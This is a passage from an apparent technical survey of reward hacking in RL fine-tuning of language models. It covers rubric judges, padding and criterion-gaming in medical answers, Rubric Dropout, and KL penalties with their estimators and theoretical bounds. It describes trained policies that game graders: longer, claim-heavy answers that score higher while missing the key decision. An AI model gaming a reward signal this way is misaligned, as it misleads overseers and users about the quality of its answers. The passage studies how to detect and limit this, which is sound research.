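The two judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, although the weaker one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when a response met only part of a compound criterion, implied the required content without stating it, or merely addressed roughly the right topic. A policy can easily produce such responses. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge was still improving at the end.

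### Criteria that reward the presence of something

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves out something important. Even with the stronger training judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model. The trained policy had gained mostly on completeness and on criteria about whether something is present, but had become less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

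A criterion that asks whether a response mentions dehydration can only be met by adding text. If few criteria penalize padding or false claims, a policy can raise its score by mentioning as many things as it can. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gains on such criteria coincided with longer responses that made more claims. Judges without a rubric rated these responses lower. This evidence is correlational, so it doesn't establish that the criteria caused the lower ratings.

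*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the cause more directly. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then evaluated it on the detailed rubric for each question and on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. The detailed rubric score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but the score on the physicians' criteria, which measure whether the response gets the important decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the prompt "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case.

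The trained policy's answers were about four times as long as the original model's, but length probably doesn't explain the problem, because cutting the answers by 42% didn't change their score on the physicians' criteria. The researchers instead blame the way a rubric adds up points, which lets a policy make up for missing the one decision that matters by meeting several easy criteria. They tested this incentive before training by editing the original model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

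The damage depended on the subject. Two judges without a rubric preferred the trained policy to the original model for writing and dialogue, but they disagreed for science.

### A sigmoid under group normalization

A bounded transform such as PAR's sigmoid can sometimes still help within a single group when training uses GRPO. GRPO's division doesn't change the ratio between two advantages, so in the earlier example of five responses, PAR with a reference score of 3 still brings the filler's advantage close to that of the best honest response.

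But under GRPO, PAR loses the property that made it useful in PPO, where the incentive to raise the score further fades once the policy scores far above the reference. Suppose four of five responses score 5 points above the reference, and the fifth, an exploit, scores 9 points above it. Their PAR rewards differ by less than 0.007, but GRPO's normalization still gives the exploit an advantage of 2, the same as the raw scores would give. The sigmoid has no effect on the advantages whenever a group contains only two distinct scores.

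Fu and colleagues compared PAR with the raw score under GRPO, using groups of five responses, a reward model as the grader and prompts from HH-RLHF. On Llama3.1-8B, the policy trained on the raw score reached a win rate of about 0.68 and then fell to 0.52, while its proxy reward kept rising. The policy trained with PAR showed the same divergence, but its final win rate was about 0.62. DPO reached about 0.74. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither policy showed lasting exploitation, and the final win rate was slightly higher with the raw score (0.84) than with PAR (0.81). The two Gemma models showed only mild divergence late in training, with or without PAR.

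Each win rate comes from 256 test prompts, which gives a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The 3-point difference on Qwen3-4B-Base could easily be due to chance. The 10-point difference on Llama3.1-8B is more convincing, though it comes from a single pair of runs.

Fu and colleagues take PAR's smaller effect under GRPO, which has no critic, as evidence that PAR works mainly by making the critic more stable. But GRPO also adds division by the group's standard deviation, which would weaken PAR even if the critic had nothing to do with its success. Dr. GRPO has neither a critic nor this division, so testing PAR with it could separate the two explanations. If PAR's benefit returned, the critic could not be the main reason for it.

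### Limiting what one criterion can contribute

Bounding a rubric's total score doesn't limit how much of an update can depend on one criterion. If the responses in a group are otherwise tied, one criterion can account for the whole update.

Rubric Dropout, the remedy that Yang and colleagues propose, targets individual criteria. At each training step, it removes a random subset of the criteria, typically 30% to 50%, and scores all responses to a prompt on the rest. In a tied group, an exploit of one criterion has an advantage of 2.65 when that criterion stays in and zero when it drops out. If half the criteria drop out, the average is 1.32. A response that beats the others on ten criteria keeps an average advantage of about 2.64, because independent dropout removes all ten only once in 1,024 steps. The method therefore weakens narrow gains much more than broad ones. (A real improvement on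 a single criterion also loses half its push.)

Repeated criteria weaken this protection. If three criteria reward the same template, all three drop out together only one time in eight. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that groups similar criteria and drops each group as a unit. This version improved the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

With half the criteria dropped independently, the 8-billion-parameter model's average gold score over the same steps rose from 28.2% to 30.1% on the medical task and from 50.4% to 57.4% on the science task. The peaks were about the same with and without dropout, and the science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout. The researchers ran nearly every setting only once. When they repeated a medical run with a smaller model, the two averages were 23.1% and 26.2%. That gap is larger than the medical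 gain from dropout, so the gain could be chance. The science gain is more than twice the gap.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead combines the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if a response meets all of its criteria. Meeting an easy criterion then earns nothing if the response fails a critical one in the same group. Just grouping the existing criteria recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. The full method also gives each group a condition that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It raised the final score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Points from one group can also still make up for failure in another.

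### KL penalties with a rubric judge

The KL penalty also limits exploitation, but GRPO's division by the standard deviation weakens it where score differences are small. As with standardized scores, dividing by a standard deviation $s$ has about the same effect as multiplying beta by $s$. With a beta of 0.04, the effective coefficient on the original score scale is about 0.0045 in the mixed group before any bonus and 0.00013 in the tied group with a bonus of 0.01. Relative to the score gained, the penalty is therefore about 34 times weaker when the policy moves toward an exploit that separates otherwise equal responses.

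The KL penalties in these experiments were weak, absent or unreported. Fu and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.005. The main runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had no KL penalty. Wang and colleagues describe the objective in CHERRL as KL-regularized but give no coefficient, and neither do Yang and colleagues. The declines in quality are therefore not evidence that a strong penalty would fail.

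Two comparisons suggest that a stronger penalty is not an easy solution. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when the coefficient was raised, the score on the physicians' criteria recovered only once the policy had stopped learning. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) finds that, after enough training, GRPO produced better results without a KL penalty than with one. With the penalty, performance on some guidelines, such as giving a detailed and specific solution, clearly worsened as training continued.

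## How a KL penalty limits what an exploit can earn

The rubric experiments leave open how much protection a strong KL penalty would give, but theory provides some answers. A KL penalty penalizes the policy for producing a response more often than the reference policy does, but unlike a ceiling, it doesn't change the grader's scores. Whether an exploit increases the policy's net reward therefore depends on how much it adds to the score and how rare it is under the reference policy.

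### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt, the goal of training with a KL penalty is to maximize

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \text{beta} \times D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where the first term is the policy's average score. Earlier sections used the formula for the best policy without deriving it. In full, it is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\text{beta}}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\text{beta}}.$$

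Dividing by $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why no other policy does better, solve the formula for the score, as DPO does, but keep the constant:

$$r(y) = \text{beta} \times \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \text{beta} \times \ln Z.$$

Substituting this into $J$ makes the $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel and leaves the identity that *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states:

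$$J(\pi) = \text{beta} \times \ln Z - \text{beta} \times D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. So $J$ reaches its maximum, $\text{beta} \times \ln Z$, when the policy equals $\pi^*$.

The formula describes where training is heading, but a real run may stop well short of $\pi^*$. For example, a response with a probability of 0.001 appears in only about one in 125 groups of eight samples, so the policy may take a long time to learn from it.

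### One exploit, worked through

Suppose the reference policy uses an exploit in one response out of 1,000, the exploit adds a bonus $b$ to the score, and all responses would otherwise score the same. The formula multiplies the exploit's probability by $e^{b/\text{beta}}$ and then rescales, so the best policy uses the exploit in a share

$$\frac{0.001\, e^{b/\text{beta}}}{0.001\, e^{b/\text{beta}} + 0.999}$$

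of its responses. With a bonus of 1 and a beta of 0.1, the multiplier is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the share is 96%. Capping the bonus at 0.5 reduces the multiplier to $e^5$, or about 148, and the share to 13%.

| Bonus | Beta | Bonus ÷ beta | Exploit's share | KL divergence in nats | Average bonus earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 96% | 6.43 | 0.957 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.065 |
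| 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 13% | 0.51 | 0.129 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 1.2% | 0.02 | 0.006 |

A score limit and a KL penalty multiply each other's effect, because the share depends only on the ratio of the bonus to beta. Halving the bonus halves the exponent, and so does doubling beta. Doing both divides it by four. (The two changes have different side effects. Doubling beta also weakens the pull toward better responses, while the cap affects only scores above it.)

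The KL penalty explains why the share drops so steeply. A policy that uses the exploit half the time has a KL divergence of 2.8 nats from the reference policy, and one that always uses it has a divergence of ln 1000, or 6.9 nats. At a beta of 0.1, the penalties are 0.28 and 0.69 points. A bonus of 1 adds 0.5 points at half use and 1 point at full use, which is more than the penalty in both cases. A bonus of 0.5 adds only 0.25 and 0.5 points, which is less than the penalty in both cases, so the policy does better with a smaller share.

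With a beta of 0.1, the exploit takes over half of the responses once its bonus exceeds 0.69, and 99% once the bonus exceeds 1.15. Each tenfold drop in the exploit's reference probability raises both thresholds by 0.23. With a bonus of 1, an exploit that the reference policy uses once in 100 responses reaches a share of 99.6%, while one that it uses once in a million reaches 2.2%. The KL penalty also holds back rare but excellent answers, a problem that *SAGE* (2026) raises for reasoning tasks. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the same kind of threshold for whole strategies, meaning families of responses that approach a problem in the same way.

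The penalty is most effective against gibberish. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) used a search algorithm to find strings of tokens that an open reward model scores highly. Llama 2-chat gives the best of these strings a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama 2-chat, and its average score would rise by about 0.02 points.

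These figures assume a fixed reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that $k$ rounds of training, each starting from a reset reference, eventually have the same effect as dividing beta by $k$. A second round would therefore raise the capped exploit from 13% to 96%.

### The score as evidence

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets the formula for $\pi^*$ as Bayes' rule, which multiplies prior odds by the strength of the evidence to get posterior odds. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\text{beta}}$ is the evidence and $\pi^*$ is the posterior. In the example, the prior odds of the exploit are 1 to 999. The grader's bonus of 1 multiplies these odds by about 22,000, so the posterior odds are 22 to 1.

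Beta determines how much weight the evidence gets. Doubling beta reduces the factor of 22,000 to its square root, 148. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a very weak penalty amounts to taking the grader's verdict as absolute truth, while a strong one allows only a modest update.

Without a KL penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues point out that this would happen even with a perfect grader. The penalty therefore serves to preserve the original model's variety and fluency as well as to limit exploitation.

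They also separate choosing a target distribution from training a policy to match it, which helps in diagnosing exploitation. If an exploit makes up 96% of $\pi^*$, the target itself is wrong, and a better optimizer will only reach it more reliably. A developer who can recognize the exploit can choose another target, such as the reference policy with all exploitative responses removed. In the example, that target's KL divergence from the reference policy is only 0.001 nats, because dropping a rare behaviour adds little divergence, while making one common adds a lot.

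Korbak and colleagues say that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as beta and doesn't explain why average reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of KL divergence in earlier training runs. But the formula for $\pi^*$ does predict such growth when scores under the reference policy follow a normal distribution.

### A limit on the error a policy can exploit

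The one-exploit example assumes a particular bonus and reference probability, but a more general limit needs only the range of the grader's errors. The error $e(y)$ is the proxy reward minus the gold reward, and we assume it always lies between $-B$ and $B$. The limit applies to how much a policy at a KL divergence of $K$ nats from the reference policy can raise its average error above the reference policy's average, $\bar{e}$.

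We can reuse the fact that no policy achieves a $J$ above $\text{beta} \times \ln Z$. This holds for any reward and any coefficient, so take $e - \bar{e}$ as the reward and $1/t$ as the coefficient, where $t$ is any positive number. Rearranging gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \bar{e} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{1}{t} \ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t(e - \bar{e})}\right].$$

By a standard result called Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm on the right is at most $t^2B^2/2$ when $e$ lies between $-B$ and $B$. The whole right-hand side is then at most $K/t + tB^2/2$. This is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/B$, which gives

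$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] - \bar{e} \;\le\; B\sqrt{2K}.$$

If a judge's scores and the true quality both lie between 0 and 1, for example, $B$ is 1. A policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats can then gain at most 0.2 points from the judge's errors, and one at 0.5 nats can gain at most 1 point. At 2 nats the limit is $2B$, the distance from the lowest possible error to the highest, so the bound adds no information above 2 nats. PPO runs can go well beyond that.

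A tighter version is available if large errors are rare under the reference policy. An error is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma$ if

$$\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[e^{t(e - \bar{e})}\right] \le \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}$$

for every positive or negative $t$. Roughly, extreme errors must be no more common than they would be under a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The same steps then give a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For bounded errors, $\sigma$ is never more than $B$ and is often much smaller.

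The parameter $\sigma$ can be much larger than the error's standard deviation, so using the standard deviation in its place can make the limit too low. In the example with a bonus of 1, the error is 1 for the exploit and 0 otherwise. Its standard deviation under the reference policy is 0.032, but the smallest $\sigma$ that satisfies the condition is 0.27. At 2.76 nats, the policy can use the exploit half the time and gain 0.5 points. The correct $\sigma$ gives a limit of 0.63, while the standard deviation would give 0.07. Estimating $\sigma$ from samples is also risky, because there is a 37% chance that 1,000 responses from the reference policy contain no exploit.

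Kwa and colleagues prove a broader but less specific result. If the error is light-tailed, meaning that extreme values are exponentially rare, limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain from error, and this gain approaches zero as the KL divergence does. A KL limit does not bound the gain when the error is heavy-tailed.

The inequality applies equally to real improvement, so a small KL budget restricts good and bad changes alike. Aouad and colleagues used it for their ceiling on gold reward, with $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the gold reward. Suppose gold reward and error are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. At 2 nats, a policy could gain at most 2 points of gold reward or at most 1 point of error, but not both, because both gains use the same KL budget. The policy that maximizes the proxy reward gains 1.79 points of gold reward and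 0.45 points of error.

The inequality also applies to the gold reward with its sign reversed, so average quality can't fall more than $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$ below its starting value. At 2 nats this allows a drop of two standard deviations, which would be terrible, but the guarantee holds however bad the grader is.

### How training programs charge the penalty

For a sampled response, the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies splits into one term per token:

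$$\ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \sum_t \ln \frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. PPO usually charges each term to the reward of its own token, while the grader's score arrives only at the last token, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. GRPO puts its KL term in the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes.

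The KL divergence of a whole response is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with length. If the two policies differ by an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token response has a divergence of 2 nats and a 2,000-token response has 20. A KL limit that suits short answers can therefore be much too tight for long chains of reasoning. The penalty also discourages padding. At a beta of 0.05, the additional 1,800 tokens would lower the reward by 0.9 points. But padding adds nothing to the penalty if the reference policy would have continued in exactly the same way.

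Whether the KL penalty is in the reward or the loss affects which tokens training discourages. An early token can steer a response into text that the reference policy would rarely produce. When the penalty is in the reward, the early token's advantage includes the penalties on all later tokens, so training discourages the early token. If the penalty is in the loss instead, each term adjusts only the probability of its own token. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that putting the penalty in the loss this way captures at best part of the gradient of the full KL divergence.

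### Good estimates can have bad gradients

Most programs estimate the KL divergence with one of three formulas, known as k1, k2 and k3. Writing $\rho$ for the sampled token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy, they are

$$k_1 = \ln \rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\ln \rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1 + \ln \rho.$$

The next table applies them to the earlier exploit, which has a reference probability of 0.001, when the policy uses it half the time. For simplicity, the table treats the whole response as a single choice.

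| Estimate | If the sample is the exploit | If it is an ordinary response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.21 | −0.69 | 2.76 |
| k2 | 19.31 | 0.24 | 9.78 |
| k3 | 5.22 | 0.31 | 2.76 |

Both k1 and k3 average to the true value of 2.76 nats, while k2 is much too high. k1 varies a lot and is negative for some samples, so an estimate from a few responses can be negative, even though a KL divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the Kullback--Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes an estimator with less variance. GRPO uses k3, which is never negative and usually varies less than k1. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize this choice in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* because it is based on how well k3 estimates the value of the KL divergence, whereas training uses the gradient, where the estimates behave quite differently.

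Changing the policy changes both the value of the KL estimate on a given response and how often the policy produces that response. When the estimate is in the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the first effect. The result is a multiplier for each sampled response, which makes the response less likely if it is positive and more likely if it is negative.

| Estimate and placement | Multiplier | Exploit | Ordinary response |
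|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ln ρ | 6.21 | −0.69 |
| k2 in the loss | ln ρ | 6.21 | −0.69 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − 1/ρ | 0.998 | −0.998 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correct multiplier is $\ln \rho$. Both k1 in the reward, which is PPO's usual choice, and k2 in the loss give this multiplier, even though k2 is a poor estimate of the KL divergence itself. Putting k1 in the loss instead gives every sampled response the same multiplier. The resulting gradient terms average to zero, so the penalty adds noise without restraining the policy.

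With k3 in the loss, the gap between the two multipliers is 2.0 instead of 6.9, which makes the pull away from the exploit about 3.5 times weaker in this example. Liu and colleagues note that the k3 multiplier can't exceed 1 however far the policy's probability rises above the reference's, while $\ln \rho$ keeps growing. When the policy almost never does something that the reference policy often does, the k3 multiplier can become very large and destabilize training.

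Their experiments agree with this analysis. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with a beta of 0.5. Putting k1 in the loss gave almost the same training curves as using no penalty. With k2 in the loss, the policy stayed closer to the reference than with k3, and its rewards and response lengths varied less.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained two larger models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the MATH problems:

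| Estimate and placement | Correct gradient? | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | yes | stable |
| k1 in the loss | no | unstable in several runs |
| k3 in the reward | no | partial or complete collapse at every beta tried |
| k3 in the loss | no | stable |

Of the two stable options, k1 in the reward produced more accurate models than k3 in the loss. At a beta of 0.05, Qwen's relative improvement in accuracy was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions. Llama's was 16% and 4%, respectively.

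Applying k3 to a whole response instead of to each token makes its problems worse, because $1/\rho$ is then a product of many token ratios and can be extremely large. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) reports this problem in diffusion language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. With k3, the gradients spiked sharply. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted unchecked, and the researchers preferred k2. As a compromise, *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

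Another bias appears when the program updates the policy on responses from an older version, as large training systems often do to save time. The program must then weight each term by the probability ratio that PPO uses. PPO applies this weight to any penalty in the reward, but Liu and colleagues found that programs commonly omit it for a penalty in the loss. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works out which weights different forms of the penalty need. An imperfect penalty can still be better than none. When Shah and colleagues trained on responses from much older policies, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both stabilized runs that were unstable without a penalty.

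### Forward KL gives a rare exploit more room

The gradient of k3 in the loss is not just a weaker version of the right one. Tang and Munos show that, for a single choice, it is the exact gradient of a different penalty, $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. This is the forward KL divergence, and the usual $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the reverse one. (Some works, including theirs, use the names the other way round.)

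Reverse KL averages over the policy's responses, so it is large when the policy often does something that the reference policy hardly ever does. Forward KL averages over the reference policy's responses instead, so it is large when the policy stops doing things that the reference policy often does. An exploit therefore raises forward KL only to the extent that it replaces ordinary behaviour. If the policy uses the example's exploit half the time, reverse KL is 2.76 nats but forward KL is only 0.69 nats.

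The best policy changes too. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) derives the optimum for both penalties. Under forward KL it is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\text{beta} \times \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda - r(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. The exponential has disappeared. For a rare exploit whose bonus $b$ is well above beta, the formula gives a share of about $1 - \text{beta}/b$, which doesn't depend on the exploit's reference probability.

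| Exploit's reference probability | Bonus | Share under reverse KL | Share under forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 96% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 | 13% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 2.2% | 90% |

Beta is 0.1 in every row. Under forward KL, neither capping the bonus at 0.5 nor the exploit's rarity does much to limit exploitation. To keep an exploit with a bonus of 1 below half of all responses, a developer would need a beta of about 0.5, compared with 0.145 under reverse KL.

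These percentages aren't predictions for an actual GRPO run. GRPO applies k3 to one token at a time, after text that the policy has written, and Tang and Munos point out that the resulting gradient isn't the gradient of any KL divergence between whole responses. Group normalization also changes the effective bonus, and the policy has to sample a one-in-a-million exploit before it can learn to use it.

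The choice matters little while the policy stays close to the reference, where the two divergences are nearly equal. When Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, the k3 loss and the correct gradient gave about the same trade-off between reward and KL divergence. They also trained a model of the same size to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model, and this time it started far from its target. The correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress.

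The mathematics experiments with these estimators all checked answers against known solutions, so the policies had no judge to exploit. Whether GRPO's usual penalty gives rare exploits more room is therefore still untested. CHERRL would be a good setting for that test, because the experimenter controls the bonus and can measure how often the untrained policy earns it.

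## When a KL penalty fails to protect real quality

Although a KL penalty with a well-chosen coefficient should in theory keep a rare exploit rare, Gao and colleagues found that the penalty improved gold reward no more than stopping training early would have.

### A penalty that acts like early stopping

Gao and colleagues trained a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy reward model of the same size, and repeated the run with several KL penalty coefficients. Gold reward at any given KL divergence was the same for every coefficient. A larger coefficient only made the policy settle at a smaller KL divergence.

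Proxy reward did depend on the coefficient. At a given KL divergence, it was higher with the penalty than without, probably because the penalty discourages changes that increase KL divergence without raising proxy reward. Gold reward did not rise with it, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. The researchers therefore left the penalty out of all their other experiments. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly used PPO's default settings.

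A later test with a model judge supports them. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a 14-billion-parameter judge that gave its verdicts without reasoning first. It tested KL coefficients of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a much larger gold judge, all the policies exploited the training judge to a similar degree.

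Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues got a different result in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained three sizes of Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of user instructions, and stopped every run early according to its win rate. Adding a KL penalty still raised the final win rate by 4 to 9 percentage points, which it should not have done if it were only a substitute for early stopping.

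Two features of the setup may explain the disagreement. The researchers searched for the best KL coefficient at each model size, which gave the penalized runs more chances to do well. They also made only one update per batch of responses, so PPO's limit on the probability ratio never took effect. Gao and colleagues suspected that PPO's built-in restraint was reducing overoptimization in their runs. If so, an explicit penalty could reduce overoptimization more in runs without that restraint.

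### Unlimited reward for almost no KL divergence

A KL penalty can fail completely if the grader occasionally gives enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem applies when scores under the reference policy have a heavy upper tail. This means that for every positive number $a$,

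$$e^{ax} \times P(\text{score} > x) \to \infty \quad \text{as } x \to \infty,$$

so extreme scores become rarer more slowly than any exponential. If the average score is finite, then for any target average, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget.

The proof builds such a policy. Choose a high threshold $t$ and let $p$ be the reference policy's probability of scoring above it. Multiply the probabilities of all responses above $t$ by the same factor, so that together they have a probability of $c/t$, and scale the others down evenly. The average score then rises by roughly $c$ or more, because a probability of $c/t$ now sits on scores above $t$. The KL divergence is about

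$$\frac{c}{t} \ln \frac{c/t}{p}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/p)$ grows more slowly than $t$, so this expression shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose the probability of a score above $t$ is $t^{-2}$. One response in a trillion then scores above a million, and those responses average two million. A policy that raises their share to one in 10,000 increases its average score by about 200. The KL divergence is about 0.0017 nats, so with a beta of 0.1 the penalty is less than 0.0002 points.

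The table shows what an increase of at least 100 requires at different thresholds. The last column is for a light tail, where the probability of a score above $t$ is $e^{-t}$.

| Threshold t | New probability of a score above t | KL divergence, heavy tail (nats) | KL divergence, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00002 | 100 |

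Real quality hardly changes, because 9,999 of every 10,000 responses in the middle row come from the same distribution as before. If gold reward has a light tail, its average approaches the reference policy's average as the KL divergence goes to zero. The failure is catastrophic because the optimization achieves nothing. In the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, the constant $Z$ is infinite at every beta, so no best policy exists and a higher net reward is always available.

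The theorem proves that such policies exist, but training may not find one. A response with a probability of one in a trillion would practically never appear in a sample, so the policy would have to approach it through intermediate steps that also raise the score. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They think the score and the KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, in which case real quality might grow too.

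### Why a ceiling removes this case

If every score lies between −5 and 5, moving 0.0001 of the probability to higher-scoring outputs can raise the average score by at most 0.001. A sigmoid also limits the gain, because it bounds the scores. Standardizing doesn't limit it, because dividing all scores by the same number leaves the tail just as heavy.

The limit must apply to each response's score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider a developer who instead applies a bounded function to the average score and then subtracts the KL penalty. If the scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise the average far into the range where the function is nearly flat, with almost no KL divergence. The bounded reward can then hardly rise any further, so the policy gains most by reducing the KL divergence toward zero, which leaves real quality where it started.

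Clipping also does harm when extreme values are real. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and a trading system with clipped rewards isn't trained to treat a ruinous loss as worse than a large one.

### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were approximately normal. Starling's scores were also approximately normal for 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, but were ambiguous for random tokens. The researchers also searched for high-scoring strings and found none with both a large score and a small KL divergence.

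This evidence points to light tails, but it can't rule out heavy ones. A sample of 16,000 says little about events with a probability of one in a million. The search also covered only a tiny part of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible sequences. And the tests measured scores, although the argument about real quality concerns errors. (A light-tailed score could in principle combine a heavy-tailed error with a heavy-tailed quality that cancels it, which the researchers consider unlikely.)

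If these reward models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why gold reward falls in ordinary training. Kwa and colleagues prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without bound as the KL penalty weakens. They conclude that in practice the errors depend on quality.

One of their examples shows how much this matters. Quality follows a standard normal distribution. The grader is exactly right about responses with a quality above 1 or below −1, and for the rest it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. Now keep only responses that score above 10. A correctly graded response needs a quality above 10, which has a probability below $10^{-23}$. A response with a quality of 1 needs an error of 9, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. Practically everything that passes is therefore a mediocre response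 with a lucky error. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit of average quality at 0 as the threshold rises. It should be 1, because the better mediocre responses need less luck.)

In a slightly different version of the example, the grader's errors affect only responses with a quality between −2 and −1. Strict selection then lowers average quality from 0 to about −1, even though the errors are not heavy-tailed.

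### Exploits that are already common

Many exploits that policies learn, such as padding an answer, are neither rare nor extreme in score. As in the earlier self-praise example, going from using an exploit 10% of the time to using it every time takes only 2.3 nats of KL divergence. Starting from 30%, it takes 1.2 nats.

Suppose an exploit adds 0.5 to the reward and beta is 0.1. If the reference policy uses the exploit in 1 of every 1,000 responses, the best policy under the KL penalty uses it in 13%. If the reference policy uses it in 10% of responses, the best policy uses it in 94%. A reward ceiling helps only if it is below the exploit's score. If honest responses score 3 and exploitative ones score 3.5, a ceiling of 5 changes nothing.

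A stronger penalty can help, but it also holds back good behaviour. Keeping the common exploit below half of all responses requires a beta of at least 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the rare one. At a beta of 0.23, a real improvement that is as common as the common exploit and adds the same 0.5 points would also stay below half.

*ARMOR* (2026) reports that a KL penalty with a beta of 0.1 failed to keep training stable. The researchers used the best model so far as the reference policy and continued training in the phase where overoptimization appears. The policy improved only briefly before becoming unstable. They explain that a policy can concentrate on a few shortcuts without a large penalty if the reference policy already uses them. When they used the original base model as the reference instead, performance deteriorated quickly.

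*GuirlVG* (2025), which trains models to locate items on a computer screen, makes the same observation about rewarded responses that were already likely under the original model. To address this, it multiplies beta by the reward divided by the maximum possible reward, which worked better than a fixed beta in its tests. But the multiplier is at most 1, so it can't raise the penalty on a common exploit above what the original beta would give.

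### A reference policy that only imitates people

The KL penalty can also be small for an exploit that appears nowhere in the reference policy's training data. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that language models learn to predict what people write. A careful predictor stays uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that those people would never take.

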